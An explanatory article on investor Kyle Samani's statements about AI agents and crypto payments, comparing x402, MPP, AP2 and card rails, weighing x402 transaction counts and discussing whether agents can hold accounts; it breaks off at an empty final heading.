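# Kyle Samani on AI agents and crypto payments

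## What Samani has said about AI agents and crypto, 2023 to 2026

The investor Kyle Samani co-founded Multicoin Capital, a firm that buys cryptocurrencies and backs companies that build on them. He is often associated with the claim that AI agents will pay for things, identify themselves and raise money over blockchains rather than through banks. His known remarks on agents' payments are few and short, though he has commented at much greater length on what blockchains are good for in general.

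An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, such as buying a service, without a person approving each step. A blockchain is a ledger of who owns what, which many computers keep together in place of one bank. The units on the ledger are called tokens. Most tokens, including bitcoin, rise and fall in price. A stablecoin, such as USDC, is a token meant to hold the value of a currency, usually one US dollar.

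An owner spends tokens with a wallet, which is software that holds a secret key. The wallet uses the key to sign an instruction, such as moving five dollars from one address to another. The computers that keep the ledger check the signature and, if it is valid, update the ledger. This works the same way whether a person or a program holds the key. Such a system is called permissionless because any person or program can use it without an institution's approval, whereas a bank opens an account only for a customer whose identity it has checked. Much of the case for putting agents on "crypto rails" starts from this difference. The term means blockchains used to move money in place of bank transfers and card networks.

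### Career and holdings

In early 2025, Samani described how he got into crypto on Tokenized's podcast *Crypto Venture Investing in 2025*. He had exited a healthcare startup when, in March 2016, he came across Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs as well as recording balances. It struck him that he could program it to move value in any way he wanted. He said Bitcoin had never interested him and still didn't. He launched Multicoin in May 2017 and its hedge fund that October.

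Ethereum's fees climbed as traffic grew, so Samani looked for a faster chain. His first pick, EOS, failed and cost the fund a lot of money. His bet on Solana paid off. By his account, its founder, Anatoly Yakovenko, stood out from the 20 or 30 other teams raising money at the time because he refused to depend on unsolved problems in computer science and had a product in mind, a trading venue to match Nasdaq. The rival founders talked about making "web3" big, the hope that social networks, games and much else online would move onto blockchains and belong to their users. Samani remembers choosing Solana for finance, though he was speaking with years of hindsight and may have made the decision sound neater than it was.

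Multicoin bought Solana's token, SOL, in three private rounds at $0.04, $0.20 and $0.23. DL News, in *Multicoin founder says he's still 'mega long' Solana despite resignation cash out*, put the firm's gain at 39,000% or more, even after the price falls of early 2026. By then Samani was also chairman of Forward Industries, a listed company that buys and holds SOL. Multicoin and two other firms had led a $1.65 billion private investment in the company in September 2025, and by mid-January 2026 it held almost seven million SOL, worth about $623 million.

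Users of Solana pay its fees in SOL, so Samani stands to gain from more traffic on the network, whether people or programs send it. He also said on Tokenized that he kept all his dollar wealth on a blockchain and lent it out for interest. He has never been a neutral observer, though that doesn't make his forecasts wrong.

### 2023: two lists of four

In June 2023 Multicoin published *The Convergence of Crypto and AI* under Samani's name. An editor's note discloses that ChatGPT wrote the vast majority of the text, including most of the title, and that italics mark the passages Samani wrote himself. A speech synthesizer produced the audio version from samples of his voice. The essay is decent evidence of which ideas he was willing to put his name to, but not of how he reasoned about them.

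The essay describes four links between crypto and AI. The first is a market in which people rent out their idle graphics cards, the chips that train and run AI models. The essay names three obstacles. Cards differ too much for every card to take every job. Training methods assumed very fast connections between chips, which cards scattered across the internet lack. And a customer cannot know whether a stranger's computer ran the code, though reputation systems and staking (the owner puts up tokens and loses them for cheating) might reduce this problem. Multicoin had already invested in one such market, Render Network.

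The second link concerns human feedback, the ratings people give a model's answers, which are used to improve the model through further training. A developer could pay raters in its own tokens instead of cash. The case for this is stronger for specialist models than for general ones. It is also stronger for raters who earn well elsewhere, because the tokens should vest slowly and people who rate answers for a living need money for rent. The suggested payment for those people is cash, such as USDC.

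The third link is machine learning whose results can be proved to a blockchain. Running a model on the chain itself costs too much, so another computer would run it and supply a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way for others to check a computation without repeating it. The example given is a program that moves deposits between lending pools to earn more interest, and must weigh the yield and risk of every pool before each move. The fourth link is proof that photographs and other media are authentic. Devices and editing software would sign the media with a key, and a registry on a blockchain would tie keys to real people.

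The four do not include payments by agents. The payments the essay describes go to people who own graphics cards or rate answers. The program that moves deposits is the closest to an agent because it decides where funds go, but it manages savings and doesn't buy anything.

Samani mentioned agents a few weeks later, on a summer podcast that Solana Compass summarized in *Kyle Samani on Crypto's Role in AI, Consumer Tech*. He gave a different list of four: decentralized markets for graphics cards, AI agents with crypto wallets, AI computation that preserves privacy, and decentralized markets for training data. Only the graphics cards are clearly on both lists. He ranked them as the most pressing because he expected the chip shortage to last up to three years.

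Solana Compass mentions wallets only as an item in the list. The summary quotes Samani on games, encryption and social tokens (tokens tied to a person or community), which he thought "will be a thing". It also records his estimate that bots already produced a substantial majority of internet traffic, but does not link this to payments. He spent much of the conversation on consumer apps, which he was urging every company in Multicoin's portfolio to build.

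### 2025: "asset ledgers"

By early 2025 Samani defined blockchains very narrowly. "Blockchains are asset ledgers, and they are not more than that," he said on Tokenized, adding that he chose the dull accounting term to annoy his peers. The ledger shows who owns which assets at any moment, and those assets can be dollars, shares, debts or a futures position. Sending someone five dollars is a payment. A trade, such as five dollars for a share, is two payments joined so that neither happens without the other. In his view that one operation covers effectively everything in payments and finance.

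One of the hosts, Cuy Sheffield, who runs crypto at the card network Visa, asked about payments and stablecoins. Samani answered by discussing people and companies. He doubted that any American with a Bank of America account wanted USDC instead. He said the demand came from places such as Mexico, India and Southeast Asia, where people want dollars and distrust the local currency. He suspected, but said he couldn't prove, that they held more than half of the $150 to $200 billion in stablecoins then outstanding. He also expected remittance companies to replace their existing systems with stablecoins that year because stablecoins were faster and cheaper. This is a fairly concrete argument against banks and wire services, but it rests on the needs of savers abroad and people sending money across borders. An agent working for an American company with an American bank account would need some other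 reason to use a blockchain, which Samani did not give.

AI came up near the end, when the hosts asked about other trends and Samani returned to graphics cards. He said that thousands of smaller data centers had spare chips, and that two companies in Multicoin's portfolio, io.net and Kuzco, were renting them out to run AI models and had combined annualized revenue above $30 million. He classed these markets as decentralized physical infrastructure networks (DePIN), which pay people in tokens for running equipment.

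His standard example of DePIN was Helium, whose members put wireless hotspots in their windows. A network with one hotspot is useless to customers, and nobody knows in advance whether 20,000 or 400,000 will be enough. The first people to buy hotspots therefore take the greatest risk of earning nothing, and Helium gives them more tokens to compensate. Samani admired this as a way of raising capital from strangers around the world. DePIN also fits his view that blockchains only track assets, since the blockchain's role in Helium is to record who holds the tokens.

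His other appearances that year were similar, as far as their contents are public. Lightspeed's *The Solana Thesis* (2025), recorded in January, has a segment of about four and a half minutes called "DePIN & AI", the same pairing he made on Tokenized. An earlier Lightspeed episode, Blockworks' *Why Solana Will Eventually Flip Ethereum*, presented stablecoins and DePIN as crypto's "killer use cases". At the All-In Summit, a conference run by the hosts of the All-In podcast, he spoke about moving stock markets onto blockchains and building trading into group chats, sports and media. According to the summary in *Multicoin Capital's Kyle Samani on Internet Capital Markets* (2026), which doesn't mention agents, he complained that existing financial rails keep dollars from people abroad who want them. In November, Origins' *Internet Capital Markets with Kyle Samani* (2025) had chapters on what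 happens to banks and on whether web3 had lived up to its promise, but none on agents.

The record through the end of 2025 contains one line from Samani on AI agents and crypto, in a 2023 list, and no extended argument that agents will pay over blockchains.

### 2026: departure and a shorter list

In February 2026 Multicoin, which then oversaw $6 billion, wrote to its investors that Samani would move from management to an advisory role. He said he wanted to take time off and explore other areas of technology. Weiss (2026), in *Crypto hedge fund Split Capital winds down*, later cited his exit as one of several signs that crypto investing was struggling.

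Hours before the announcement, Samani published a post on X that he then deleted. DL News preserved the English wording. He wrote that crypto was "just fundamentally not as interesting as many crypto enthusiasts wanted", himself included. He had once believed in web3 and in "dapps", applications that run on a blockchain, but no longer did. He wrote that crypto was still "going higher", but that the interesting questions had already been answered, except for how to keep transactions on a public ledger confidential.

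His public statement the same day had a different tone. He said he was "still mega long SOL, mega long crypto". He asked to take his share of Multicoin's main fund in Forward Industries shares and warrants instead of dollars, and expected his personal stake in that company to rise substantially. The Solana Compass article *Samani*, drawing on a report by DeFi Planet, reports that in statements around his departure he described the blockchain as primarily a ledger that would reshape finance, and that he still believed in stablecoins, DePIN and DeFi. DeFi, or decentralized finance, means lending and trading through programs on a blockchain.

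On 6 February, Multicoin published a new statement of its beliefs, *Multicoin Capital's Investment Thesis*, by Spencer Applebaum, Tushar Jain and Shayon Sengupta (2026). *Multicoin Capital's Investment Thesis* contains the firm's most explicit sentence about agents that month, which says that stablecoins give AI agents "a straightforward way to send and receive payments". It also calls crypto a necessary substrate for a world in which agents multiply internet commerce by several orders of magnitude. Samani did not sign the piece, and a disclosure beneath it attributes the views to its authors alone.

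Multicoin's new thesis discusses agents in two sentences, under the last of its eight investment themes. "Straightforward" is easy to accept given how a wallet works, but "necessary" is a much larger claim, and the post doesn't argue for it. Its evidence is about finance in general. Applebaum and colleagues report that 19 of the 20 crypto projects with the most revenue are directly related to finance or payments. They conclude that blockchains are "fantastic asset ledgers" and that this is their core value, which is close to Samani's formulation a year earlier. Multicoin's 2019 manifesto had bet on three trends: open finance, money independent of states, and web3. The new thesis reports progress on the first two but gives no result for web3.

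Samani was blunter on 1 June 2026, when he posted, "Web3 is dead. All we have is DeFi and depin." He was repeating in public the substance of his deleted remark from four months before, so the earlier remark was not just a bad mood. Solana Compass warned readers to weigh his incentives, since Multicoin had invested heavily in both categories, including Helium and the mapping network Hivemapper in DePIN. The warning is fair, but investors who believe in a category will tend to own it, so the overlap doesn't show whether his belief or the investments came first.

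He returned to agents that spring, when some developers were proposing that agents pay "cross-chain", with the money passing from one blockchain to another on its way to the seller. According to a short Traders Union item, *Kyle Samani*, he pointed out that this adds cost and complexity, and asked why agents would do it when they could use x402 or "mpp". The x402 protocol, begun by the crypto exchange Coinbase, lets a program pay for a web request, usually in stablecoins. "Mpp" is the Machine Payments Protocol, which, according to BlockEden.xyz, the payments company Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo launched in March 2026 as a competitor to x402. Stellar's *Agentic Payments*, a guide for developers on another blockchain, treats the two as complementary and supports both.

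Samani's exact wording is uncertain, because Traders Union paraphrased his question and still called him managing partner of Multicoin. The remark dates from March at the earliest, when MPP launched. As reported, Samani assumes that agents will make payments and that cheap ways to do so exist. He compares one crypto arrangement with two others, one of them built partly by a company whose main business is card payments, and he leaves out banks. The question doesn't obviously benefit his old firm, because Applebaum and colleagues name LI.FI, which routes transfers between blockchains, as an example of a promising investment.

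### Whether the statements conflict

Under the heading "Conflicting statements", DL News contrasted the deleted post with Samani's stated wish to take time off and explore new areas of technology. Those two hardly conflict, since finding crypto less interesting than he had hoped would give him a reason to look elsewhere. The post is harder to reconcile with his being "mega long" crypto, but it can be done. The post is mainly about how many uses blockchains have, while the "mega long" statement is about whether the assets on them will gain value. He could think blockchains are merely a better financial system and still want to own a lot of crypto, and in the post itself he predicted higher prices.

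Samani's views did change between 2023 and 2026, though. He had expected social tokens to catch on and pressed his companies for consumer apps, but he had given up on both by the time he resigned. The shift was under way at least a year earlier, when he called blockchains asset ledgers and nothing more, so the February post seems to state bluntly a view he already held.

The narrower view affects some uses of crypto by agents more than others. Payments still fit, because if a blockchain's basic function is to move five dollars from one owner to another, it needs no new capability when the sender is a program. The June post doesn't mention payments or stablecoins, but in February he reportedly included stablecoins among the uses he still believed in. Raising money also fits, since issuing tokens to backers is asset record-keeping, and it was the part of Helium he admired most. Tokens could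 therefore still fund what he calls zero-employee companies, businesses whose work AI agents do under some human guidance.

Governance and identity are harder to fit into Samani's idea of an asset ledger. Solana Compass reports that he thought most of the interesting questions about social and governance uses either had answers or had failed to attract lasting users. Running an organization by token vote is a governance use. The fourth idea in the 2023 essay, a registry that ties keys to people, records identity, not ownership, so it falls outside his definition of an asset ledger. His former partners have kept more of that idea than he has. Applebaum and colleagues still want cryptography that can verify "what's real online", and they list zkMe, an identity-checking company, among their investments.

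## How agents pay over blockchains and by card

Other advocates make the argument that Multicoin's thesis leaves out, and most of them start with fees. In *Who Pays the Agent?*, a report for the crypto trading firm Keyrock, Harvey points to the fixed fee of roughly 30 cents on each card payment. An agent that bought a three-cent weather reading by card would pay ten times its price in fees. Harvey puts the cost of settling the same payment in stablecoins at $0.0001 on a "layer 2", a cheap blockchain built on top of a larger one, such as Base, which Coinbase started on Ethereum. He concludes that agents have to use blockchains for payments this small.

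Speed is another argument for paying over blockchains. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) quotes Eric Jardine, head of research at the blockchain analytics firm Chainalysis, who calls speed and cheap settlement a "perfect combination" for AI-to-AI commerce. Blockchains also settle payments at night and on Sundays, when many bank transfers are delayed. In Multicoin Capital's *Frontier Ideas For 2025* (2025), Samani's partner Tushar Jain praised Solana's near-instant settlement and compared its $0.001 fee with $30 for a bank wire. However, he was arguing for putting securities on blockchains and did not mention agents.

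Keyrock also cites worldwide reach and programmable settlement as advantages of blockchain payments, according to Oramas (2026) in *AI Agents Are Starting to Spend Money Online*. A seller in any country can receive USDC at an address without finding a card processor that serves that country. Programmable settlement means that payments follow rules written in code, such as a daily spending limit or release on delivery. Fireblocks, which sells wallet software to companies, also cites programmability and says that cards, subscriptions and identity checks slow agents down.

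Cards can match some of this, since card issuers can also set spending limits and card networks already reach most countries. It is much harder for cards to match the cost of very small payments.

### One x402 payment

In 1997 the engineers who wrote the rules for web requests reserved a reply code, 402, for "Payment Required". Websites hardly used it, because no payment system could handle a few cents at a reasonable cost. Coinbase revived the code in May 2025 as x402. Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, a study for the blockchain analytics firm TRM Labs, describes how a payment works. For a one-cent weather reading, the steps are these:

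1. The agent sends an ordinary web request for the reading.
2. The seller's server replies with code 402 and a price. As Splunk's *The Agent Economy* explains, the reply also names the address to pay, the currency and the blockchain.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorization to move one cent of USDC to that address. The agent repeats its request with the signed authorization attached.
4. A facilitator, a service that deals with the blockchain on the seller's behalf, checks the authorization and submits the transfer. It also pays the network's fee.
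5. The server sends the reading.

The agent and the seller don't need to have heard of each other beforehand. The agent has no account with the seller, and no person approves the purchase, but a developer must first put stablecoins in the agent's wallet as an allowance.

### The same purchase by card

To pay by card, a person usually has to set up an account with each seller. The developer signs up with the weather service, enters a card number and receives an API key, a password that a program sends with its requests. When the agent uses the key to request a reading, the server sends the reading and adds one cent to the developer's bill.

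At the end of the month, or when the bill reaches an agreed amount, the seller's payment processor sends a charge through the card network to the bank that issued the card. The bank approves or refuses it, and the seller usually receives the money, minus the fee, a day or more later. Many sellers avoid the risk of an unpaid bill by charging a deposit to the card and deducting the price of each request from it.

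Payment works a little differently when an agent shops for a person. Tiger Research, which covers crypto in Asia, gives the example of a user who registers a card on a platform and asks an agent to arrange a business trip to Tokyo for about $1,400. The agent chooses a flight and hotel within the budget and pays for them with the card. The user registers the card only once for the platform, so this is hardly more work than x402.

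### What 1,000 one-cent requests cost

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests for data at one cent each, $10 in all. A typical online card fee in the United States is 2.9% of the payment plus 30 cents. The table compares this fee with Jain's figure for Solana and Harvey's for a layer 2.

| Payment system | 1,000 separate payments | One combined payment |
|---|---|---|
| Card, 2.9% plus 30 cents | $300.29 | $0.59 |
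| Solana, $0.001 per payment | $1.00 | $0.001 |
| Layer 2, $0.0001 per payment | $0.10 | $0.0001 |

Jain's figure dates from January 2025, and blockchain fees change with traffic and token prices. The other two prices were still in use in 2026. In *Your Software Is About to Start Paying Its Own Bills*, bitfinance put the Stripe fee on a $0.31 card payment at nearly 31 cents, as the formula gives, and the cost of a USDC transfer on Base at about a hundredth of a cent.

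Charging a card separately for each request would add $300 in fees to a $10 data purchase, which nobody would pay. Combining the requests into one card payment reduces the fee to 59 cents, less than the fees for 1,000 separate payments on Solana. Making the combined payment on a blockchain is cheaper still, but the saving is 59 cents on a $10 purchase.

A buyer and seller can combine requests into one bill if the buyer keeps returning and one of them trusts the other with a few dollars. An agent that wants one reading from each of 1,000 unfamiliar sellers can't combine its requests this way, so the blockchain has a very large advantage in that case. A middleman could reduce that advantage by billing the agent once and paying the sellers in bulk, but the agent could then buy only from sellers who had signed up with the middleman.

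How much this matters depends on whether agents mostly buy from strangers. A running account suits an agent that calls the same language model all day. Developers of x402 seem to agree. Hodge notes that some sellers already accept one payment for a batch of purchases, and Suiche reports in *When Machines Pay Machines* that the protocol's second version added sessions for heavy users, such as those buying answers from language models.

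### The case for existing rails

The payments company Increase takes what it calls a boring view, that the existing payment rails are best. In *Agentic commerce*, Ballantyne, an engineer there, begins with a holiday in the Alps that ChatGPT helped him plan. He would have liked it to book the hotels and trains too, using his credit card. He wanted the rewards, but he cared more about the card network's system for disputing charges, because he expects scammers to target agents.

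Ballantyne expects businesses to behave the same way. An agent can check whether an invoice is genuine and matches the agreed price, but the company will pay it by card or bank transfer because suppliers prefer to be paid that way. He concedes that cost could be a problem when an agent pays websites small sums for articles or data. He suspects sellers will settle such payments in batches, as part of wider business relationships.

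He also makes a testable forecast that payments started by agents will rise sharply over two years, while the mix of cards, bank transfers and other methods behind them stays about the same. This forecast suits the business of Increase, which sells software access to bank and card systems. Harvey's conclusion likewise suits the businesses of Coinbase and Tempo, which collaborated with him on his report.

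Advocates answer the point about batches by saying that an agent shouldn't need a business relationship at all. Fireblocks describes an x402 purchase as one exchange with "no account, no invoice". Harvey argues that blockchains have already won the smallest payments by default, and he expects larger ones to follow as people build ways to trust agents with money.

The second half of that forecast is weaker than the first. At the rate above, the hotel pays a $14.80 card fee on a $500 room. A traveler who switched to stablecoins would save nothing unless the hotel offered a discount, and would lose the right to dispute the charge through the card network. Harvey himself says that agents probably shouldn't have unsupervised access to a user's funds until they stop making things up.

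Visa divides the market in much the same place. Its *Agentic payments from the ground up*, which summarizes a study with the data firm Artemis, separates "macro" commerce, such as booking a flight for someone, from "micro" commerce between programs, usually for well under a dollar. Visa assigns macro purchases to cards and micro purchases to stablecoins, and expects some tasks to use both. Visa paid for the study and has an obvious interest in keeping large purchases on cards, but it is notable that a card network concedes the small ones.

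### Rival protocols and the card companies

x402 has several rivals, though they do different jobs. Google's AP2 lets a seller verify that a user authorized an agent's purchase. ACP, from OpenAI and Stripe, lets someone buy from a shop inside a conversation with an AI assistant. MPP, the protocol from Stripe and Tempo that Samani reportedly mentioned alongside x402, is the closest to it, because it also covers programs that pay for data or computing. According to Harvey, it accepts cards and stablecoins, as well as bitcoin sent over the Lightning network.

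Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps merchants and agents establish that they can trust each other. When Visa (2025) announced the protocol, it said it was working with Coinbase on compatibility with x402. 451 Research (2026) describes a single connection Visa has since built, which lets merchants accept purchases under Visa's own protocol and those of Stripe, OpenAI and Google.

Mastercard and Stripe are also backing both card and blockchain payments. Both companies, along with Visa and Google, joined the foundation that took over x402 in July 2026. Mastercard spent $1.8 billion on BVNK and Stripe paid $1.1 billion for Bridge, both of which are stablecoin payments companies. Harvey includes these deals in a total of more than $8 billion that established companies have spent to secure a place in machine payments. Most of that total is Capital One's $5.15 billion purchase of Brex, whose main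 business is corporate cards, so the total is poor evidence of demand for stablecoins.

If agents pay over blockchains, they may often do so through the companies that run card payments now. The advocates would then be right about cost, but the change would be much smaller than replacing those companies.

### How much agents pay

Several firms have counted x402 payments, which anyone can see on the blockchains that carry them. Their totals differ a good deal.

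| Source | What it covers | Payments | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey (Keyrock) | May 2025 to April 2026 | 176 million | $73 million | 41 cents |
| Visa and Artemis | May 2025 to 21 April 2026, without identified tests and wash trades | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |
| Hodge (TRM Labs) | May 2025 to September 2026, on Base, Solana and Polygon | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |

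The dates for Keyrock's count come from OpenZeppelin (2026). In its summary, Visa describes the average payment as "a fraction of a cent", but dividing total value by the number of payments in Visa's own figures gives about 14 cents for x402 and about 22 cents for MPP. MPP settled some $25,000 in 115,000 payments in its first few weeks.

In a report on North America published on 14 October 2026, Chainalysis counted about 138.5 million x402 payments on Base by the end of the third quarter, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025, according to Ishtiaque's *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (2026). This figure excludes Solana, which had carried more than 35 million by August (Solana Compass, *Solana flips Base in daily x402 transactions for the first time*, 2026). FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) puts the total across all blockchains at more than 165 million payments,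 worth over $50 million.

Keyrock's running totals had already reached 176 million and $73 million five months earlier. Since a running total cannot shrink, the firms must be counting different things. They differ partly in which blockchains they include and how they identify an x402 payment. Hodge, for example, counts only transfers through facilitators known to TRM Labs.

Filtering matters more. Visa and Artemis removed tests and wash trades, in which someone pays themselves to make a service look busy. Their total covers almost the same months as Keyrock's and has about 60% as many payments but only a fifth of the value. If Artemis and Keyrock began with similar data, the payments Artemis removed averaged close to 90 cents, compared with 14 cents for those it kept. Much of the value in Keyrock's total may have come from people paying themselves.

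Some published figures for x402 are disputed or conflict with each other. In March 2026 Noah Levine, a partner at the investment firm a16z crypto, disputed statistics from x402's own website that Bloomberg had reported, and Artemis backed him, according to MEXC's *a16z and Artemis question hype around AI agent payments* (2026). Splunk cites about 75 million payments worth $24 million in 30 days, and Solana Compass gives almost the same monthly count in August. But Cryptopolitan reports 8.7 million payments in the week of 17 August, the busiest of 2026 up to that point. Even at that pace, a month would have fewer than 40 million. Solana Compass also gives Solana about 70% of x402 volume that month, while Cryptopolitan says almost everything ran on Base.

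The number of payments can also rise while their total value falls. A July briefing, Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), says that volumes on x402 had "materially tapered off" and asks whether incentives had produced the early demand. The record week in August is consistent with this, because its 8.7 million payments came to only $367,950, about four cents each, compared with the average of $1.4 million a week implied by Keyrock's total.

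Grigera Naón, citing Chainalysis, reports that more than 87% of payments were for less than 10 cents. The argument about card fees is strongest for payments this small. But according to Roy, in *Coinbase’s x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*, an earlier Chainalysis analysis found that payments above $1 made up 95% of the value. A card fee is 33 cents on a $1 purchase, or 33%, but 88 cents on a $20 purchase, or 4.4%.

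The purchases have changed from month to month. Hodge found that speculation dominated late 2025, much of it apparently people creating meme tokens, joke currencies bought in the hope that their price will jump. A single payment contract took most of the money in the first half of 2026, and AI services recovered in the middle of the year. FintecDaily reports that answers from AI models are the largest category in the Chainalysis data, followed by data and search. Spending is also concentrated among few buyers. The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* reports that, in a later update from Visa and Artemis, some 4,000 wallets accounted for about 90% of the filtered spending.

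None of these figures shows that an AI agent made the payment. Chainalysis studied x402 because Coinbase designed it for agents, but a scheduled script can also use it and leaves the same record on the blockchain. Chainalysis found signs of regular use. The median wait between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes, and about 90% of the active wallets it tracked received more money within 30 days. Those wallets probably belong to people with continuing work, but that work could be ordinary automation.

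Hodge tried to separate the two. He first removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which cut the $52.7 million to $25.62 million. He then used a loose test that counted as an agent any payer whose payments went through a facilitator, averaged under a dollar and varied in size. A stricter test also required that the pattern last for months and that the payer either appear in a public registry of agents or have paid more than one seller. Agents accounted for 7.5% of the remaining money on the loose test and 0.6% on the strict one.

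The tests could easily miss real agents. An agent that buys the same data at the same price every hour looks like a script, as Hodge acknowledges, and one that makes larger purchases fails the loose test. His is still the most careful of these attempts to count agents rather than payments. He estimates that agents spent between $150,000 and $1.9 million over about 16 months.

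## Whether an agent can hold an account, and who answers for it

The other common argument for crypto rails is about who can have an account. It has four steps:

1. Banks must by law check who their customers are, a duty called know-your-customer, or KYC.
2. An AI agent is neither a human being nor a company, so it has no legal identity for a bank to check.
3. An agent therefore can't open a bank account.
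4. It can hold a crypto wallet, because any program can generate a key without proving who runs it.

Advocates conclude that agents will pay over blockchains. The best-known version of this argument comes from Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of Coinbase, who predicted on X on 9 March 2026 that agents would very soon make more transactions than humans, according to FinTech Weekly (2026). "They can't open a bank account, but they can own a crypto wallet," he added, as quoted by Kennedy (2026) in *When AI agents start making payments*. Coinbase's chief financial officer, Alesia Haas, had already made the same point at a Federal Reserve conference, according to the *Transcript of Payments Innovation Conference* (2025). Coinbase sells wallets for agents and co-founded USDC, so it would gain if Armstrong and Haas were right.

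Samani is not known to have made this argument. The nearest Multicoin source is *Inverting The Human-Agent Relationship* (2025), an essay by his colleague Shayon Sengupta. Sengupta wrote that agents "lack the concepts of identity or property rights" and depend on human institutions. He suggested a registry where agents could build up credentials and a reputation. He thought agents would need crypto rails, but his reason was that they would hire people in many countries and currencies.

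The legal problem in step 2 remains in step 4. According to Clifford Chance's notes, an agent cannot own assets, sign contracts or bear liability in its own name, so Armstrong's "own" is too strong. An agent can control tokens by holding the key, but legally they belong to someone else or to nobody. Also according to the notes, if neither wallet in a transfer belongs to a legal person, the law doesn't recognize the transfer, and the blockchain's records could conflict with a court's.

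The wallet also needs money. A person who buys USDC through a regulated exchange goes through much the same identity check as at a bank. An agent avoids the check only if it earns its tokens or someone sends them to it.

### Spending from an owner's account

Armstrong's conclusion also assumes that an agent needs its own account. Employees buy things with company cards without having any claim on the company's bank account. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues that agents likewise need permission to spend, which a company can give them while keeping its funds in one place. The crypto firm Galaxy concedes that agents working for an organization inherit its bank accounts, cards and legal identity. The venture firm QED Investors says that Meow, a business banking platform, even lets agents open checking accounts for businesses, though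 the business is presumably still the customer.

In October 2026 large banks made it harder for agents to use their owners' accounts. Hong's *You don’t want rogue agents* (2026) reports that Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said letting in just any outside agent was too risky for the bank and its clients. JPMorgan blocks agents that log in with a customer's password but still lets customers share their data through approved services. 财联社's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限，戴蒙：客户授权后须自担责任* (2026) describes similar limits at Citi and the broker Charles Schwab, and reports that the head of Bank of America wants a human to help authorize any payment. Radar Digital's *U.S. banks block AI agents in customer accounts* (2026) reports limits at Morgan Stanley too.

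Some firms allow limited access. Schwab plans to let outside AI models read balances and investment research but not transfer money. In Germany, Scalable Capital already lets customers trade through ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The customer must approve each trade, and the assistants can't make payments or withdrawals.

The banks cite security and liability, but they may also have a commercial motive. Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warned in September that AI assistants could keep moving people's savings to whichever account pays most. American checking accounts pay about 0.1% interest, while some online banks and savings platforms pay 3.3% to 5%. Banks depend on cheap checking deposits to make loans. The chief executive of Wells Fargo called the worry completely overblown, since customers can already switch online in minutes.

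These restrictions narrow the rebuttal to Armstrong but don't defeat it. They stop an agent from signing in to a bank as the customer, but an agent that pays by card doesn't need to sign in, and its owner can give it a card with a low limit.

The access argument is strongest for an agent with no owner, because it has no owner's account to use and nobody to pass the identity check for it. Such an agent is also the hardest to hold responsible, since it can't bear liability itself and a seller it cheated might have nobody to sue. Participants at the Clifford Chance roundtable said that experiments with such agents were already under way at the margins of crypto, and that the law had no way to deal with them.

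### How AP2 delegates a purchase

An owner who lets an agent spend money needs a way to prove what the agent was allowed to buy. Google announced a protocol for this, AP2, in September 2025. Google later said it had donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets open standards, and released a version for purchases made while the user is away.

Suppose a user wants an agent to buy two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, for at most $200. According to the specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase works like this:

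1. The agent drafts two "open mandates". The Checkout Mandate covers what it may buy, and the Payment Mandate covers how much it may spend and by which method.
2. The user reads and signs both on a trusted screen. Ordinary code must run this screen, because a language model could misstate what the user is signing. The mandates name the agent's public key, so that another program can't use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.
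3. When the tickets go on sale, the seller sends the agent a signed checkout with the exact items and price. The agent signs a "closed" version of each mandate for this one purchase. A hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the checkout, ties the mandates to it.
4. The seller checks the signatures, the hash and whether the tickets fit the user's instructions. The company that supplies the card or wallet details checks the Payment Mandate in the same way before it releases them.
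5. The payment goes through, and the agent receives signed receipts for the purchase and the payment. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts are evidence of what each party saw and approved.

If the tickets cost $202, the check on the Payment Mandate fails and the agent can't pay. The Clifford Chance roundtable discussed almost the same case, a £202 product and a £200 limit, and the notes suggest that sellers would have to decide how far over the limit to accept. Under AP2, the user who set the limit makes that decision.

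AP2 works with cards as well as stablecoins because the mandates prove permission and don't move money. Once the checks are done, the payment can be a card charge or a transfer of USDC. AP2's published sample code covers both, using x402 for the stablecoin version. PayPal says the Payment Mandate can be attached to a normal card authorization, which lets the card's issuer see that an agent is involved without changing how the network operates.

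AP2 therefore removes much of the reason to give an agent its own money, at least when the agent has an owner to sign for it. Its legal weight is less certain, because no court or regulator has yet tested this kind of evidence, as Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues point out in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* A signature also does little to prove that the signer understood the authorization. Some participants at the roundtable doubted that consumers would understand what they were authorizing, especially if they gave their instructions in open-ended conversation.

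### Agents that sellers turn away

An agent with money and permission still needs a seller willing to deal with it. Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can shop and book travel, on 8 September 2026, and Amazon blocked it within two weeks. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, after asking Meta to remove its site from the assistant entirely. According to *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026), Amazon says that Meta gave it no notice and that Muse doesn't identify itself as an AI agent while browsing. Meta replies that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods and that the user approves every purchase. Daodu considers this reply weak because Amazon can't verify an approval that takes place inside Meta's product.

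TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports in its headline that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. Amazon has commercial reasons for this, since a shopper who buys through someone else's assistant may never look at Amazon's pages. A stablecoin wallet wouldn't have helped Muse, because Amazon didn't object to how it paid. Several participants at the Clifford Chance roundtable expected sellers rather than consumers to decide which agents can trade.

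### Proving who an agent works for

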